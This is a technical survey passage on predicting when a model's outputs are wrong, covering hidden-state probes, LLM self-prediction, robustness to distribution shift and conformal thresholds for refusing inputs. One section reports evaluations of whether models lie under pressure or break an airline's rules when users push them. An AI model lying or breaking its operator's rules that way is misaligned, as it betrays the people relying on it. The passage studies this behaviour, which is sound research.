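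In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) report that when a language model gets a fact wrong because it recalls a false association with the subject, its hidden states largely overlap with those for correct answers. Naming Sydney as the capital of Australia might be such an error. The hidden states for errors without such an association form a separate cluster, which makes those errors easier to detect.

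Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, reached a more favourable conclusion about hidden states, using five Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They averaged the difference between a model's hidden states for right and wrong answers over 50 questions, and scored new answers by how far their hidden states lay in that direction. In one test, these scores separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the probability the model gave to the answer's words.

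The method also picked the right answer more often than the word probabilities did. The gain was up to 32.0 percentage points on two standard sets of factual questions and between 38.1 and 51.8 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. But a direction fitted to ordinary factual questions didn't transfer to TruthfulQA.

The baseline was weak, which may explain much of this gain. Armstrong and colleagues' method used 50 labelled questions, while the word-probability baseline used none. Word probabilities also tend to penalise long answers, and the model scored each option without seeing the others. On the science questions in ARC-Challenge, Llama-3.2-1B's word probabilities picked the right option only 35.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. The answers also came from the datasets rather than from the model, so the experiment tested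 how well hidden states separate true answers from false ones, not how well they predict a model's own mistakes.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) also fitted probes to TruthfulQA, using a right and a wrong answer to each question so that topic and difficulty were the same for both. Probes trained on a measure of the model's uncertainty, instead of correctness labels, failed to distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. A language model trained on human writing may be confident in a popular falsehood, and labelled examples can correct for that. But a probe fitted to such labels might rely on shortcuts such as the wording of the true answers, a problem the next section covers.

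### Two answers to the same question

Most of these experiments compare answers to different questions, so an estimator can do well just by recognising hard ones. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) also compared right and wrong answers to the same question. The base model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and is "looped", meaning it runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. Kirin sampled four answers to each of several hundred synthetic logic questions and fitted a probe to the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of reasoning. The analysis used only answers that hadn't stated a conclusion by that point.

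On the first set of questions, the probe predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities. For a second set of 1,164 questions, Kirin added facts about each question, such as its length and the number of steps in the proof, to the baseline. The baseline then scored 0.681 and the hidden states 0.683. Together they reached 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Most of the probe's original advantage had disappeared. However, the new baseline had a slight unfair advantage because it also included which option was correct, which no user would know in advance.

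Kirin then took 73 pairs of answers, each with one right and one wrong answer to the same question. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of the pairs, while the baseline did so in 52%. Question difficulty can't explain this, since it is the same for both answers in a pair.

The text itself also contained this information. A simple classifier using word frequencies in the same 48 tokens scored 75%, and a fine-tuned text model scored 72%. Timing seems to explain much of the result. In a larger group of 237 pairs, the wrong answer arrived sooner than the right one 78% of the time. The probe picked the right answer in 76% of the pairs where the wrong answer arrived sooner, but in only 52% of the others. The probe may mostly be detecting early signs that the model will answer too soon.

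The result also didn't clearly carry over to other settings. The probe picked the right answer in 53% of pairs on mathematics problems from GSM8K, and in 57% on another version of the model. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from guessing. Someone who can sample several complete answers may not need the probe, because once Kirin's baseline included how well the samples agreed, the early probe did not measurably improve decisions about which answers to refuse.

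### Asking newer models about themselves

Probes require a model's activations, which companies generally don't provide for their leading commercial models. Researchers can still ask such a model to predict its own results. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) did this between June and August 2026 with nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They ran those three with and without reasoning.

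The models had to predict rates, not single errors, and most of the nine evaluations concern conduct, such as whether a model lies under pressure. The evaluation closest to error estimation measures accuracy in different MMLU subjects. The table shows how well five kinds of prediction correlated with a model's actual accuracy across 23 subjects, averaged over the models.

| Prediction | Correlation |
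|---|---|
| The model's own, given a description of the subject | 0.06 |
| The model's own, given the exact questions | 0.43 |
| The model's prediction for AI systems in general, given the questions | 0.40 |
| Average of other models' predictions about themselves, given the questions | 0.62 |
| Average of other models' actual accuracy | 0.83 |

Asking a model to predict its own accuracy worked hardly better than asking it to predict the accuracy of AI systems in general, and it led to higher predictions. But this test could reveal little self-knowledge, because the models mostly found the same subjects hard. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to one model.

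Self-knowledge could have helped more in other evaluations. In one, the models acted as airline agents while users pressed them to break the airline's rules. Most of the variation in behaviour was specific to each model, but the models' predictions about themselves had a correlation of only 0.11 with what they did. That figure is rough because each model predicted its behaviour in only seven conditions and saw only the start of each conversation.

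The frontier models were not clearly better than the smaller ones at making predictions about themselves. On four text-only evaluations, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.36 when they received the exact questions, compared with 0.32 for the smaller models. The sample was too small to rule out a modest advantage.

These results concern what models output when asked, so a probe of their activations might still find information missing from those outputs. But for a commercial model with no graded answers yet, other models' measured accuracy on the same subjects is a better starting point than the model's own prediction. Those accuracies can't show which questions within a subject the model is more likely to get wrong, so predicting that still requires an estimator for single inputs.

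## Testing the estimator on unfamiliar inputs and finding where it fails

An error estimator that works on one collection of inputs can fail on another, even if the developer fitted and tested it correctly. In tests from 2025 and 2026, estimators often lost much of their accuracy on new topics or datasets, though some kept it. Part of this risk is unavoidable because, without labels for the new inputs, there may be no way to tell whether the base model does well or badly on them.

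### Two worlds with the same inputs

Suppose the hospital with the fixed and portable scanners buys a third type. The base model outputs 0.9 for every X-ray from the new scanner, and no doctor has confirmed a diagnosis for any of these patients yet. Two possible worlds could differ only in how many of the new scanner's patients are ill. Both would have the same X-rays from all three scanners and the same diagnoses for the old scanners' patients.

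| New scanner | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays | Identical | Identical |
| Base model's output | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Patients with pneumonia | 95% | 50% |
| Expected squared loss | 0.05 | 0.41 |

An estimator has the same information in both worlds, so it outputs the same number. The correct answers are 0.36 apart, so that number is off by at least 0.18 in one of the worlds. A larger estimator would not help, and neither would internal features, which are also the same in both worlds. Labels would help a great deal, because among 20 patients with confirmed diagnoses, about 19 would be ill in world A and about 10 in world B.

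### Estimating average accuracy without labels

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that the same limit applies to a model's average accuracy. They consider an analyst who perfectly knows the old data, including the labels, and the new inputs. If the model could be any classifier, this knowledge determines its accuracy on the new inputs only if it also determines the probability of each label given each input. Those probabilities would be enough to work out the best possible predictions, so estimating accuracy is, in general, as hard as finding the optimal classifier.

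An assumption about how the data changed can make it possible to estimate the model's error, but different assumptions give different estimates. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia whenever an X-ray shows a shadow. Last year half the patients were ill, and a shadow appeared in 90% of the ill and 30% of the healthy. Overall, 60% of X-rays showed a shadow, and the model was wrong on 20% of all X-rays. This year 78% of X-rays show a shadow, and there are no confirmed diagnoses yet.

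If an outbreak caused the rise, shadows should still appear in 90% of the ill and 30% of the healthy. Then 80% of patients must be ill, and the model is wrong on 14%. This assumption is called label shift. If instead other clinics have started referring patients with shadows, a patient with a shadow should still have a 75% chance of being ill, and the model is wrong on 22%. This assumption is called covariate shift. The unlabelled X-rays fit both explanations equally well. Covariate shift also requires every kind of new input to occur in the old data, so it can't be assumed for the third scanner.

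Garg and colleagues nevertheless found a simple method that often works, called average thresholded confidence (ATC):

1. Measure the model's error rate on labelled held-out data, for example 10%.
2. Find the confidence level that 10% of those inputs fall below, for example 0.62.
3. Count how many of the new inputs fall below 0.62. If 24% do, the estimated error rate is 24%.

The method assumes only that the number of inputs below the threshold continues to match the number of errors, not that those inputs are the ones the model gets wrong. A developer can use it to detect that the model is making many errors on a batch of inputs, but not to estimate the error on a single input.

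The table gives the average difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, for ATC and for the model's average confidence, both with temperature scaling. Living-17 and Nonliving-26 group ImageNet's classes into broader categories, so that a model can learn a category such as "dog" from some breeds and be tested on others.

| Test images | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
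| CIFAR-10, newly collected | 6.9 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, newly collected | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Living-17, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new subtypes | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, new subtypes | 29.9 | 18.3 |

ATC was more accurate in every row, but an error of 11 or 18 points on new subtypes is too large for most purposes.

Garg and colleagues explain ATC's successes with a simplified classifier that relies on one reliable feature and one misleading one. For an animal classifier, these might be the animal's shape and the background. Errors and low-confidence inputs both come from photos where the background suggests the wrong animal, such as a cow on a beach. If such photos become twice as common, errors and low-confidence inputs both double, and ATC stays accurate. If the shapes become harder to tell apart, the number of low-confidence inputs can stop matching the number of errors,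 and ATC can overestimate accuracy.

Later methods use more evidence. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) combines confidence with how widely a model's predictions are spread. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that evidence from the evaluated model alone becomes unreliable under distribution shift, and adds a general-purpose outside model. This method instead assumes that the outside model does well on the new inputs. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (November 2026) still concludes that unlabelled data and a detector's outputs don't generally determine its performance.

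### Shortcuts in the questions

An estimator can also do well in testing by relying on shortcuts that stop working on new inputs. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) found several such shortcuts in datasets of factual questions for language models.

Some questions have faulty answer keys. One dataset asks what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in and accepts only "physics", so a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong, even though he also worked in mathematics and medicine. If many questions about people's fields have this flaw, an estimator can learn to predict an error for all of them, but this stops working once someone corrects the answer key.

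An estimator can also use a question's topic or format as a shortcut. If a model is weak in history, the estimator can do fairly well by flagging every history question, even those about Abraham Lincoln that the model can answer. In the Mintaka dataset, Llama-3-8B got 73% of yes-or-no questions right but 40% of questions with a numerical answer. Part of this gap comes from guessing, which is right about half the time on a yes-or-no question.

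Seo and colleagues measure the combined effect of such shortcuts with the approximate question-side effect, or AQE. They embed each question with sBERT, a small model with 22.7 million parameters, and train a predictor on the embeddings to forecast whether Llama-3-8B will answer correctly. The AQE is this predictor's score, here its AUROC. The predictor has no access to Llama's activations, and sBERT is too small to store many facts, so the forecast has to be based mostly on the kind of question.

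Across six datasets, the AQE ranged from 0.67 on Mintaka to 0.83 on ParaRel, a collection of simple facts. A probe on Llama's activations scored 0.89 on ParaRel, so the question embedding alone accounts for 84% of the probe's improvement over guessing.

Seo and colleagues subtract the AQE from the probe's score to estimate how much of the score comes from the model's information about itself. This estimate is rough and may overstate self-knowledge, because a larger model could find properties of the question that sBERT misses. Not everything in the AQE is a flaw. Questions about obscure people are hard for most models, so an estimator that recognises them may keep working elsewhere.

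To see what still works on new topics, Seo and colleagues regrouped the data so that no topic appeared in both training and testing. The table compares AUROCs on familiar and new topics for ParaRel and for Explain, a dataset of prompts for longer explanations of a person, place or work. "One-word confidence" is the average probability of the model's leading candidates for its first token when it is prompted to answer in one word.

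| Predictor | ParaRel, familiar | ParaRel, new | Explain, familiar | Explain, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question embedding (AQE) | 0.826 | 0.576 | 0.694 | 0.619 |
| Probe | 0.888 | 0.703 | 0.847 | 0.686 |
| One-word confidence | 0.692 | 0.731 | 0.629 | 0.623 |
| Probe and one-word confidence | 0.890 | 0.761 | 0.854 | 0.700 |

The probe lost almost half of its lead over guessing on each dataset. One-word confidence hardly changed on Explain and improved on ParaRel, where it did better than the probe. One-word confidence has only one adjustable setting, the number of candidates to average, so fitting it could capture little about which topics the model does badly on. A developer who expects new topics should keep the model's confidence as an input, even if it adds almost nothing on familiar ones.

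### Probes on new datasets

A probe can also learn shortcuts from the answer. If a model's short answers are right more often than its long ones, the probe may learn to measure length. To try to prevent this, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, add the word "True" or "False" after each answer and train the probe to predict whether the added word is accurate. The training data contain equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and half of each are marked "True" and half "False", so length alone gives no information about the label.

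The probes were trained only on trivia questions from TriviaQA, then tested without retraining on HaluEval and on PopQA, which asks about less well-known subjects. The table compares the AUROCs of ordinary right-or-wrong probes with those of the balanced ones.

| Model | Probe | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | Ordinary | 0.769 | 0.654 | 0.541 |
| Gemma-2-2b | Balanced | 0.759 | 0.745 | 0.653 |
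| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary | 0.752 | 0.694 | 0.642 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Balanced | 0.687 | 0.710 | 0.678 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Ordinary | 0.615 | 0.607 | 0.585 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Balanced | 0.732 | 0.678 | 0.573 |

The balanced probes did better than the ordinary probes in five of the six tests on new datasets. For Gemma and Llama, the ordinary probes did better on TriviaQA but worse on the other datasets, as one would expect if they had learned shortcuts specific to TriviaQA.

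The balancing makes shortcuts harder to learn but doesn't remove them. If 70% of short answers are right, a probe that combines length with the added word can still be correct on 70% of them by treating "True" as accurate and "False" as inaccurate. The non-linear probes that Bhandari and colleagues used could learn this. Some of the improvement may also come from where the activations are taken, since the ordinary probes use the end of the answer and the balanced ones use the added word. Even the balanced probes scored only 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, where models often asked for clarification and the grader counted this as an error.

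Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, ran a similar test on computer programs. Two language models wrote programs and then gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether each one was correct. Campos and colleagues fitted probes to the activations behind the verdict to predict either whether the program passed its tests or whether the verdict was right. They transferred the probes between LiveCodeBench, which has algorithmic puzzles, and BigCodeBench, which has practical tasks that use software libraries.

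| Model | Target | LiveCodeBench only | Trained on LiveCodeBench, tested on BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Verdict | 0.699 | 0.480 | 0.639 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Verdict | 0.829 | 0.478 | 0.507 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Program | 0.844 | 0.656 | 0.688 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Program | 0.793 | 0.575 | 0.649 |

A transferred probe's score needs comparing with both its score on the original benchmark and the score of a probe trained on the new one. For gpt-oss, the verdict probe dropped from 0.829 to 0.478 on BigCodeBench, but a probe trained on BigCodeBench itself did hardly better than guessing, so most of the drop comes from the new benchmark's difficulty. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe trained on BigCodeBench scored 0.639, so the transferred probe's drop to 0.480 is largely a failure of transfer.

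The probes for program correctness transferred better, mostly because they detected problems the model tends to fail. When Campos and colleagues changed the programming language instead of the benchmark, their methods had AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.81 across all programs. Among programs for the same problem, the AUROCs were only 0.58 to 0.64, so the scores are little help in choosing which of several programs to keep.

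Campos and colleagues also tried restricting a probe to features that control the model's verdict. They searched for six directions in the activations along which copying values from one run into another also transferred the verdict. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe limited to these directions scored 0.728 on verdicts in a new programming language, versus 0.668 for the full probe. For gpt-oss it scored 0.646, slightly below the full probe's 0.668, so features that control a verdict don't necessarily indicate whether it is right.

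### Two estimators that kept working

Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, gave language models eight pairs of a noun and an action word, then random filler, then a question about one of the nouns. They trained a probe to find the matching action word in the model's activations. The score was the probe's confidence if the probe and the model gave the same word, and the negative of that confidence if they disagreed.

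They then froze the probe and changed the vocabulary, the filler text or the amount of interference. The probe's AUROC for detecting errors was on average 0.100 higher than that of the model's own confidence. The probe did better for all six models under each change, and for five of the six when they combined two changes.

*Guided Star-Shaped Masked Diffusion* (Meshchaninov, Shibaev and colleagues, 2026) describes an error predictor for a text diffusion model, which writes by filling in hidden words over several rounds. The predictor marks words that the model should hide and fill in again. To train it, the researchers hid words in real text, let the model fill them in, and labeled each position where the result differed from the original. A predictor trained on general web text had an AUROC of 0.94 on that kind of text, 0.98 on children's stories, 0.94 on news, 0.92 on mathematics and 0.90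 on Python code.

Both tasks lack the shortcuts that hurt the factual probes. Ravulapalli and colleagues drew new pairs for every trial, so there were no consistently harder nouns for the probe to memorise, and the correct answer was always in the prompt. The diffusion predictor flags words that don't fit their surroundings, a similar task in stories and news articles. But its target is disagreement with the original text, so a good synonym counts as an error, while a false statement copied from the original doesn't. Neither result is good evidence that a probe for factual errors will transfer.

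### Three failures that appear in use

An estimator that passes every test can still become unreliable later if the base model is updated. The estimator learned from the old version's errors, and neither of the two successful transfer tests changed the base model. Probes are especially vulnerable because retraining can change what each activation represents. Changing the settings can also make an estimator less reliable, since longer reasoning made some failures harder for probes to predict.

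The average error rate is not enough to reveal this problem. The hospital's model was wrong on 5% of 800 X-rays from the fixed scanner and 30% of 200 from the portable one, or 100 errors in all. If an update brings both rates to 10%, the total is still 100, so the look-up table's average prediction is still right, but its AUROC falls from 0.72 to 0.5.

A developer can detect an update without new labels by storing a few hundred inputs and running them through the model regularly. If the answers vary more than they usually do between runs, something has changed. When the stored inputs have known answers, the developer can also compute the new losses immediately and compare them with the estimates for each scanner.

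The estimator can also be overconfident far from the training data. In a logistic regression, a weighted total of 2 gives a probability of 88%. An unusual input whose features are all three times as large gives a total of 6 and a probability of 99.8%, even though the estimator has learned from nothing similar. *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2022) raises this objection to ConfidNet, which can give a random input an arbitrary score with no sign that the score is unreliable. A simple check is to run the estimator on deliberately unsuitable inputs, such as X-rays of feet. If it predicts almost no error on them, it needs a separate test for unfamiliar inputs.

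The last failure comes from refusing inputs. Suppose a lender declines every application with an estimated error above 20%. It never learns whether those applicants would have repaid, so if the estimate for self-employed applicants is too high, no new evidence corrects it. Refitting on recent data makes this worse because the data contain fewer and fewer self-employed applicants. The lender's records show no problem, since they include outcomes only for accepted applications. The warning sign is a range of high estimates with no recent labels.

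A human decision can sometimes supply the missing label. *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2021) describes a system that sends its riskiest inputs to an expert. A doctor's diagnosis of a refused X-ray can show whether the model would have been right, provided the doctor makes it without relying on the model's answer. But a loan officer's decision to decline an application doesn't show whether the applicant would have repaid. To find out, the lender would have to approve a small random share of the refused applications and record which loans are repaid. If the predicted error rate on 50 such loans is 30%, the lender should find about 15 errors. If it finds five, the estimates are probably too high.

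### An estimator that reports its own uncertainty

Qiu and Miikkulainen designed a method called RED to address overconfidence. It uses a Gaussian process, which predicts a value for a new input from the values at past inputs, giving more weight to similar ones. The Gaussian process also outputs a variance, which grows as the new input gets less similar to the past inputs.

RED's target is the gap between the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and the classifier's top probability. It measures similarity using both the raw input and the classifier's full set of output probabilities, then adds the predicted gap to the top probability. With only one group of past inputs, treated as a single data point, the calculation is:

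corrected confidence = stated confidence + s × g / (1 + n)

variance = V × (1 − s² / (1 + n))

Here s is the similarity between the new input and the group, from 0 to 1, and g is the group's average gap. V is the variance in the absence of data, and n is the noise in the group's average relative to V. If the classifier states 0.90 and was right on 65% of the group, g is −0.25. With n = 0.25, the results are:

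| Similarity | Corrected confidence | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.2 × V |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.8 × V |
| 0 | 0.90 | V |

Far from the data, RED leaves the classifier's confidence unchanged and reports the maximum variance. The variance formula doesn't contain g, so it depends on where the past inputs lie and not on how wrong the classifier was there. For the hospital's third scanner, RED would report the same high variance in both worlds. That variance signals that there is little evidence either way, but it can't determine which world the hospital is in.

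Qiu and Miikkulainen tested RED on 125 tabular datasets. It found errors significantly better than the top probability did on 87 datasets and significantly worse on none. They then added unfamiliar inputs made of random numbers. RED's variance detected these better than the top probability did on 101 datasets and worse on nine. Random numbers are an artificial test. When the unfamiliar inputs were photos of house numbers, given to a classifier of animals and vehicles, average precision rose only from 83.0% to 86.3%.

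Falling back on the classifier's confidence is risky because classifiers are often overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. In the last row of the table, a user who ignores the variance would accept the 0.90. The variance also can't reveal that the correct labels for familiar-looking inputs have changed. For example, the question "Who is the prime minister?" looks the same after an election, but the right answer may be different.

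Lahoti and colleagues train ten boosted-tree models to predict a classifier's errors and treat disagreement among them as a sign of unfamiliar data. Their score adds this disagreement and the estimated noise to the predicted chance of error. They tested it on real differences between groups, for example by training classifiers on white wine and testing them on red. On the wine data, the score detected a neural network's errors with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.57 for the network's confidence. For a random forest trained on American heart patients and tested partly on European ones, the forest's own uncertainty did better, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.72 for the score.

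The sum is suitable only for ranking. It gives an input with a 50% predicted chance of error a higher score than one with a 90% chance, because the 50% prediction is more uncertain. This does little harm when few inputs have a high predicted chance of error, but a user with many such inputs should keep the parts of the sum separate.

### A test protocol

A random split puts the same topics, sources and months in both the training and test data, so it measures performance on familiar inputs only. A better test holds out whole groups:

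1. List how future inputs may differ from the current data. For a hospital, these might be new scanners, clinics and patient groups.
2. Hold out whole topics in one test, whole sources in another, and the most recent period in a third. Keep all versions of a problem, and all answers to it, on the same side of the split.
3. Choose the features, layer and settings without using the held-out groups. Campos and colleagues, for example, chose each probe's layer using only the original benchmark or language.
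4. Fit a topic-only baseline to the same labels, along with a constant and the model's recalibrated confidence.
5. Report AUROC and calibration for each held-out group separately, including the worst.
6. Repeat the checks in use, with stored inputs to detect updates and a random sample of refused inputs where labels are obtainable.

The topic-only baseline can be a table of average losses by topic or a predictor that uses a small model's question embedding, as in the AQE. The embedding predictor is harder to beat on a new topic, where the table can only return the overall average. Suppose an estimator scores 0.85 on a random split and the embedding predictor scores 0.82. If they score 0.72 and 0.55 on new topics, the estimator has learned something useful beyond topic. If they score 0.58 and 0.55, a developer should use the estimator only on topics with graded answers.

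A test on later data should also include the delay before labels arrive. If it takes two years to find out whether a loan will default, an estimator in use today can learn only from loans at least two years old. Testing it on loans made the month after its training data ends would make it look better than it will be in use.

The number of groups limits how much such a test can show. A set of 10,000 questions on eight topics contains only eight examples of a new topic. To estimate the result's uncertainty, the developer should resample whole topics instead of single questions, as Campos and colleagues did with programming problems. With so few topics, the uncertainty range will often be wide, and adding questions on the same eight will barely narrow it.

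## Using estimated error to accept, refuse, reroute or repair

The simplest way to use an error estimator is to accept answers with an estimated error below some threshold and refuse the rest. To choose the threshold, a user needs a calibration set of labelled inputs that neither the base model nor the estimator was trained on. The user can then calculate a plausible upper limit on the true error rate from the number of errors among the accepted calibration inputs.

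### Testing one threshold

Suppose a threshold accepts 400 calibration inputs and the user tolerates 5% errors. The base model is wrong on 10 of them, or 2.5%, but the true rate could be higher if the sample was lucky. To check, the user works out how likely so few errors would be at a true rate of exactly 5%:

P(10 or fewer errors) = Σ C(400, i) × 0.05^i × 0.95^(400 − i), for i from 0 to 10, = 0.0094

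This probability is below 0.05, so the threshold passes at 95% confidence. The user can also adjust the assumed error rate until the probability is exactly 0.05, which gives the one-sided Clopper–Pearson upper bound. For k errors among m accepted inputs, this bound is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and m − k. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) uses this formula to test thresholds for an image classifier.

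| Errors in 400 | Observed rate | Chance of so few at a true 5% | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.50% | 0.9% | 4.20% | Pass |
| 12 | 3.00% | 3.6% | 4.82% | Pass |
| 13 | 3.25% | 6.1% | 5.12% | Fail |
| 15 | 3.75% | 15.0% | 5.72% | Fail |

The test remains valid even though the number of accepted inputs is partly random. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) proves that, given the number accepted, the number of errors still follows a binomial distribution. A threshold must accept at least 59 calibration inputs, because with a true error rate of 5%, there would be no errors among 58 accepted inputs 5.1% of the time.

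The same test works for regression once the user decides how large an error counts as wrong. A hospital, for example, could count a predicted length of stay as wrong if it is off by more than three days. In *Beyond the Norms*, Altieri, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) flag a prediction when the chance of an error above such a tolerance exceeds a chosen limit.

### Trying many thresholds on the same data

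Users usually try several thresholds and keep the one that accepts the most inputs, which makes it more likely that a bad threshold passes by chance. If 20 thresholds all have true error rates just above 5%, each has nearly a 5% chance of passing. If the tests were independent, a formula in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives a chance of about 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, that at least one would pass. Thresholds tested on the same inputs overlap, so the real chance is usually lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

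The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each has to pass at 0.25%, which allows at most 8 errors in 400 instead of 12. The threshold with 10 errors would now fail.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) also describes fixed-sequence testing, which needs no such division. The user orders the thresholds before looking at the calibration labels, normally from strictest to loosest. The user then tests each in turn at the full 5% and stops at the first failure. A bad threshold can pass only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

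Suppose four thresholds accept 200, 300, 400 and 500 inputs, with 2, 5, 10 and 24 errors. The first three pass and the last fails, so the user can accept 400 inputs. But one unlucky failure early in the sequence ends the search.

Gogulapati's experiment shows that a strict correction can make a rule refuse more inputs than the error tolerance requires. The experiment used a network with 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and covered 315 combinations of confidence score, threshold and calibration-set size. With 1,000 calibration images and a 5% tolerance, the best rule accepted 846 images, of which the network misclassified 15. The corrected upper bound on the error rate was 4.03%, while a single test would have given about 2.7%. On 10,000 new images, the rule accepted 84.8%, and the network misclassified 2.05% of those. With 250 calibration images, the best rule accepted 70.8%.

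Gogulapati also tried combining confidence with a measure of how far the network's internal features for an image lay from those typical of its predicted class. The combined score ranked errors less well than confidence alone, and with 250 calibration images none of its thresholds passed. A weak estimator therefore does more harm when labels are scarce. The experiment used one dataset and one trained network, so other distance measures might do better.

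### Limits that a better threshold can't remove

If the base model makes too many errors, even a perfect estimator has to refuse some inputs. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives the smallest possible share. For right-or-wrong loss it is:

minimum share refused = (error rate − tolerance) / (1 − tolerance)

In one of the paper's examples, a large language model had an error rate of 24% on finding names in text. To keep the error rate on accepted inputs to 10%, the user must refuse at least 15.6% of inputs. For a smaller model with a 42% error rate, the minimum is 35.6%. With a real estimator the user must refuse more, because some of the refused answers are right.

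A threshold can also be safe on average but unsafe for one group of inputs, as *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) warns. Suppose 360 of the 400 accepted X-rays come from a fixed scanner and contain 2 errors, while the other 40 come from a portable scanner and contain 8. The threshold passes the overall test, although the model is wrong on 20% of the accepted portable X-rays. The hospital can test the two scanners separately, but 40 portable X-rays are too few for the threshold to pass, even with no errors.

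### Intervals that widen with the estimated error

Instead of refusing an uncertain prediction, a regression user can report a range around it. Split conformal prediction sets the width of the range from errors on a calibration set. In its plain form, every input gets the same width. Dividing each error by its estimated size makes the width vary:

1. Train the base model, then fit an estimator w(x) of its absolute error. Keep w(x) above a small positive minimum.
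2. For each of n separate calibration inputs, compute the score |truth − prediction| / w(x).
3. Choose the allowed share of misses, α, and sort the scores. Let q be the score in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new input, report the prediction ± q × w(x).

To keep w(x) from being too small, *Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information* (2026) fits it to cross-fitted errors instead of errors on the training data.

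Suppose a hospital predicts a range for each patient's length of stay and wants 80% coverage, meaning that 80% of the ranges should contain the true value. Its nine calibration patients are five routine cases with an estimated error of 1 day each and four complex cases with an estimated error of 4 days each.

| Patients | Actual errors (days) | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, w = 1 | 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.5, 2.0 | 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.5, 2.0 |
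| Complex, w = 4 | 1.2, 3.6, 5.2, 7.2 | 0.3, 0.9, 1.3, 1.8 |

The position is 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth-smallest score is 1.8. A routine patient with a predicted stay of 5 days gets a range of 5 ± 1.8 days, and a complex one gets 5 ± 7.2, or in practice 0 to 12.2 days. Without scaling, the eighth-smallest error is 5.2 days, so both patients would get 5 ± 5.2. That range is needlessly wide for the routine patient and too narrow for some complex ones.

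The coverage guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning that every ordering of the calibration inputs and the new input is equally likely. The new patient's score is then equally likely to take any of the ten ranks, and the range contains the true stay if the rank is eighth or lower. This happens at least 80% of the time, however bad the error estimator is. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) also gives an upper limit: without ties, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1). Distribution shift breaks exchangeability and removes the guarantee. Consecutive values in a time series usually aren't exchangeable either, which limits the guarantee for forecasting methods that scale intervals in this way, such as the one in *The Forecast After the Forecast* (2026).

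Scaling doesn't always make the ranges much shorter on average. In a simulated example in *COINS* (2026), it reduced the average length from 5.07 to 4.81 at about 90% coverage. In a simulation by Romano and colleagues, it reduced the average only from 2.91 to 2.86. Their own method estimates the 5th and 95th percentiles of the outcome directly, then uses the calibration set to widen or narrow that range. Its ranges had an average length of 1.99. The method can place the two ends at different distances from the prediction, which helps when errors are lopsided. A developer who wants to keep the base model can estimate percentiles of its signed error instead.

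### Why there is no useful guarantee for every patient

Average coverage can hide bad predictions for some people. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose ranges are right for 95% of patients overall but for none under 25.

A patient would prefer a 95% guarantee for people exactly like them. If inputs vary continuously, no calibration patient is exactly like the new one, and without assumptions the new patient's outcome could be anything. Any method with such a guarantee must therefore produce ranges of infinite expected length. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a starker version of the result, in which each range would have to contain any given number, such as a stay of 1,000 days, at least 95% of the time.

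Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker guarantee: 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. Ranges with 99.5% average coverage achieve this, because a miss rate above 5% in a group that size would push the overall miss rate above 0.5%. But those ranges are very wide, and no assumption-free method can do much better. A guarantee for a few groups chosen in advance is more practical, since the hospital can calibrate the ranges for each group separately.

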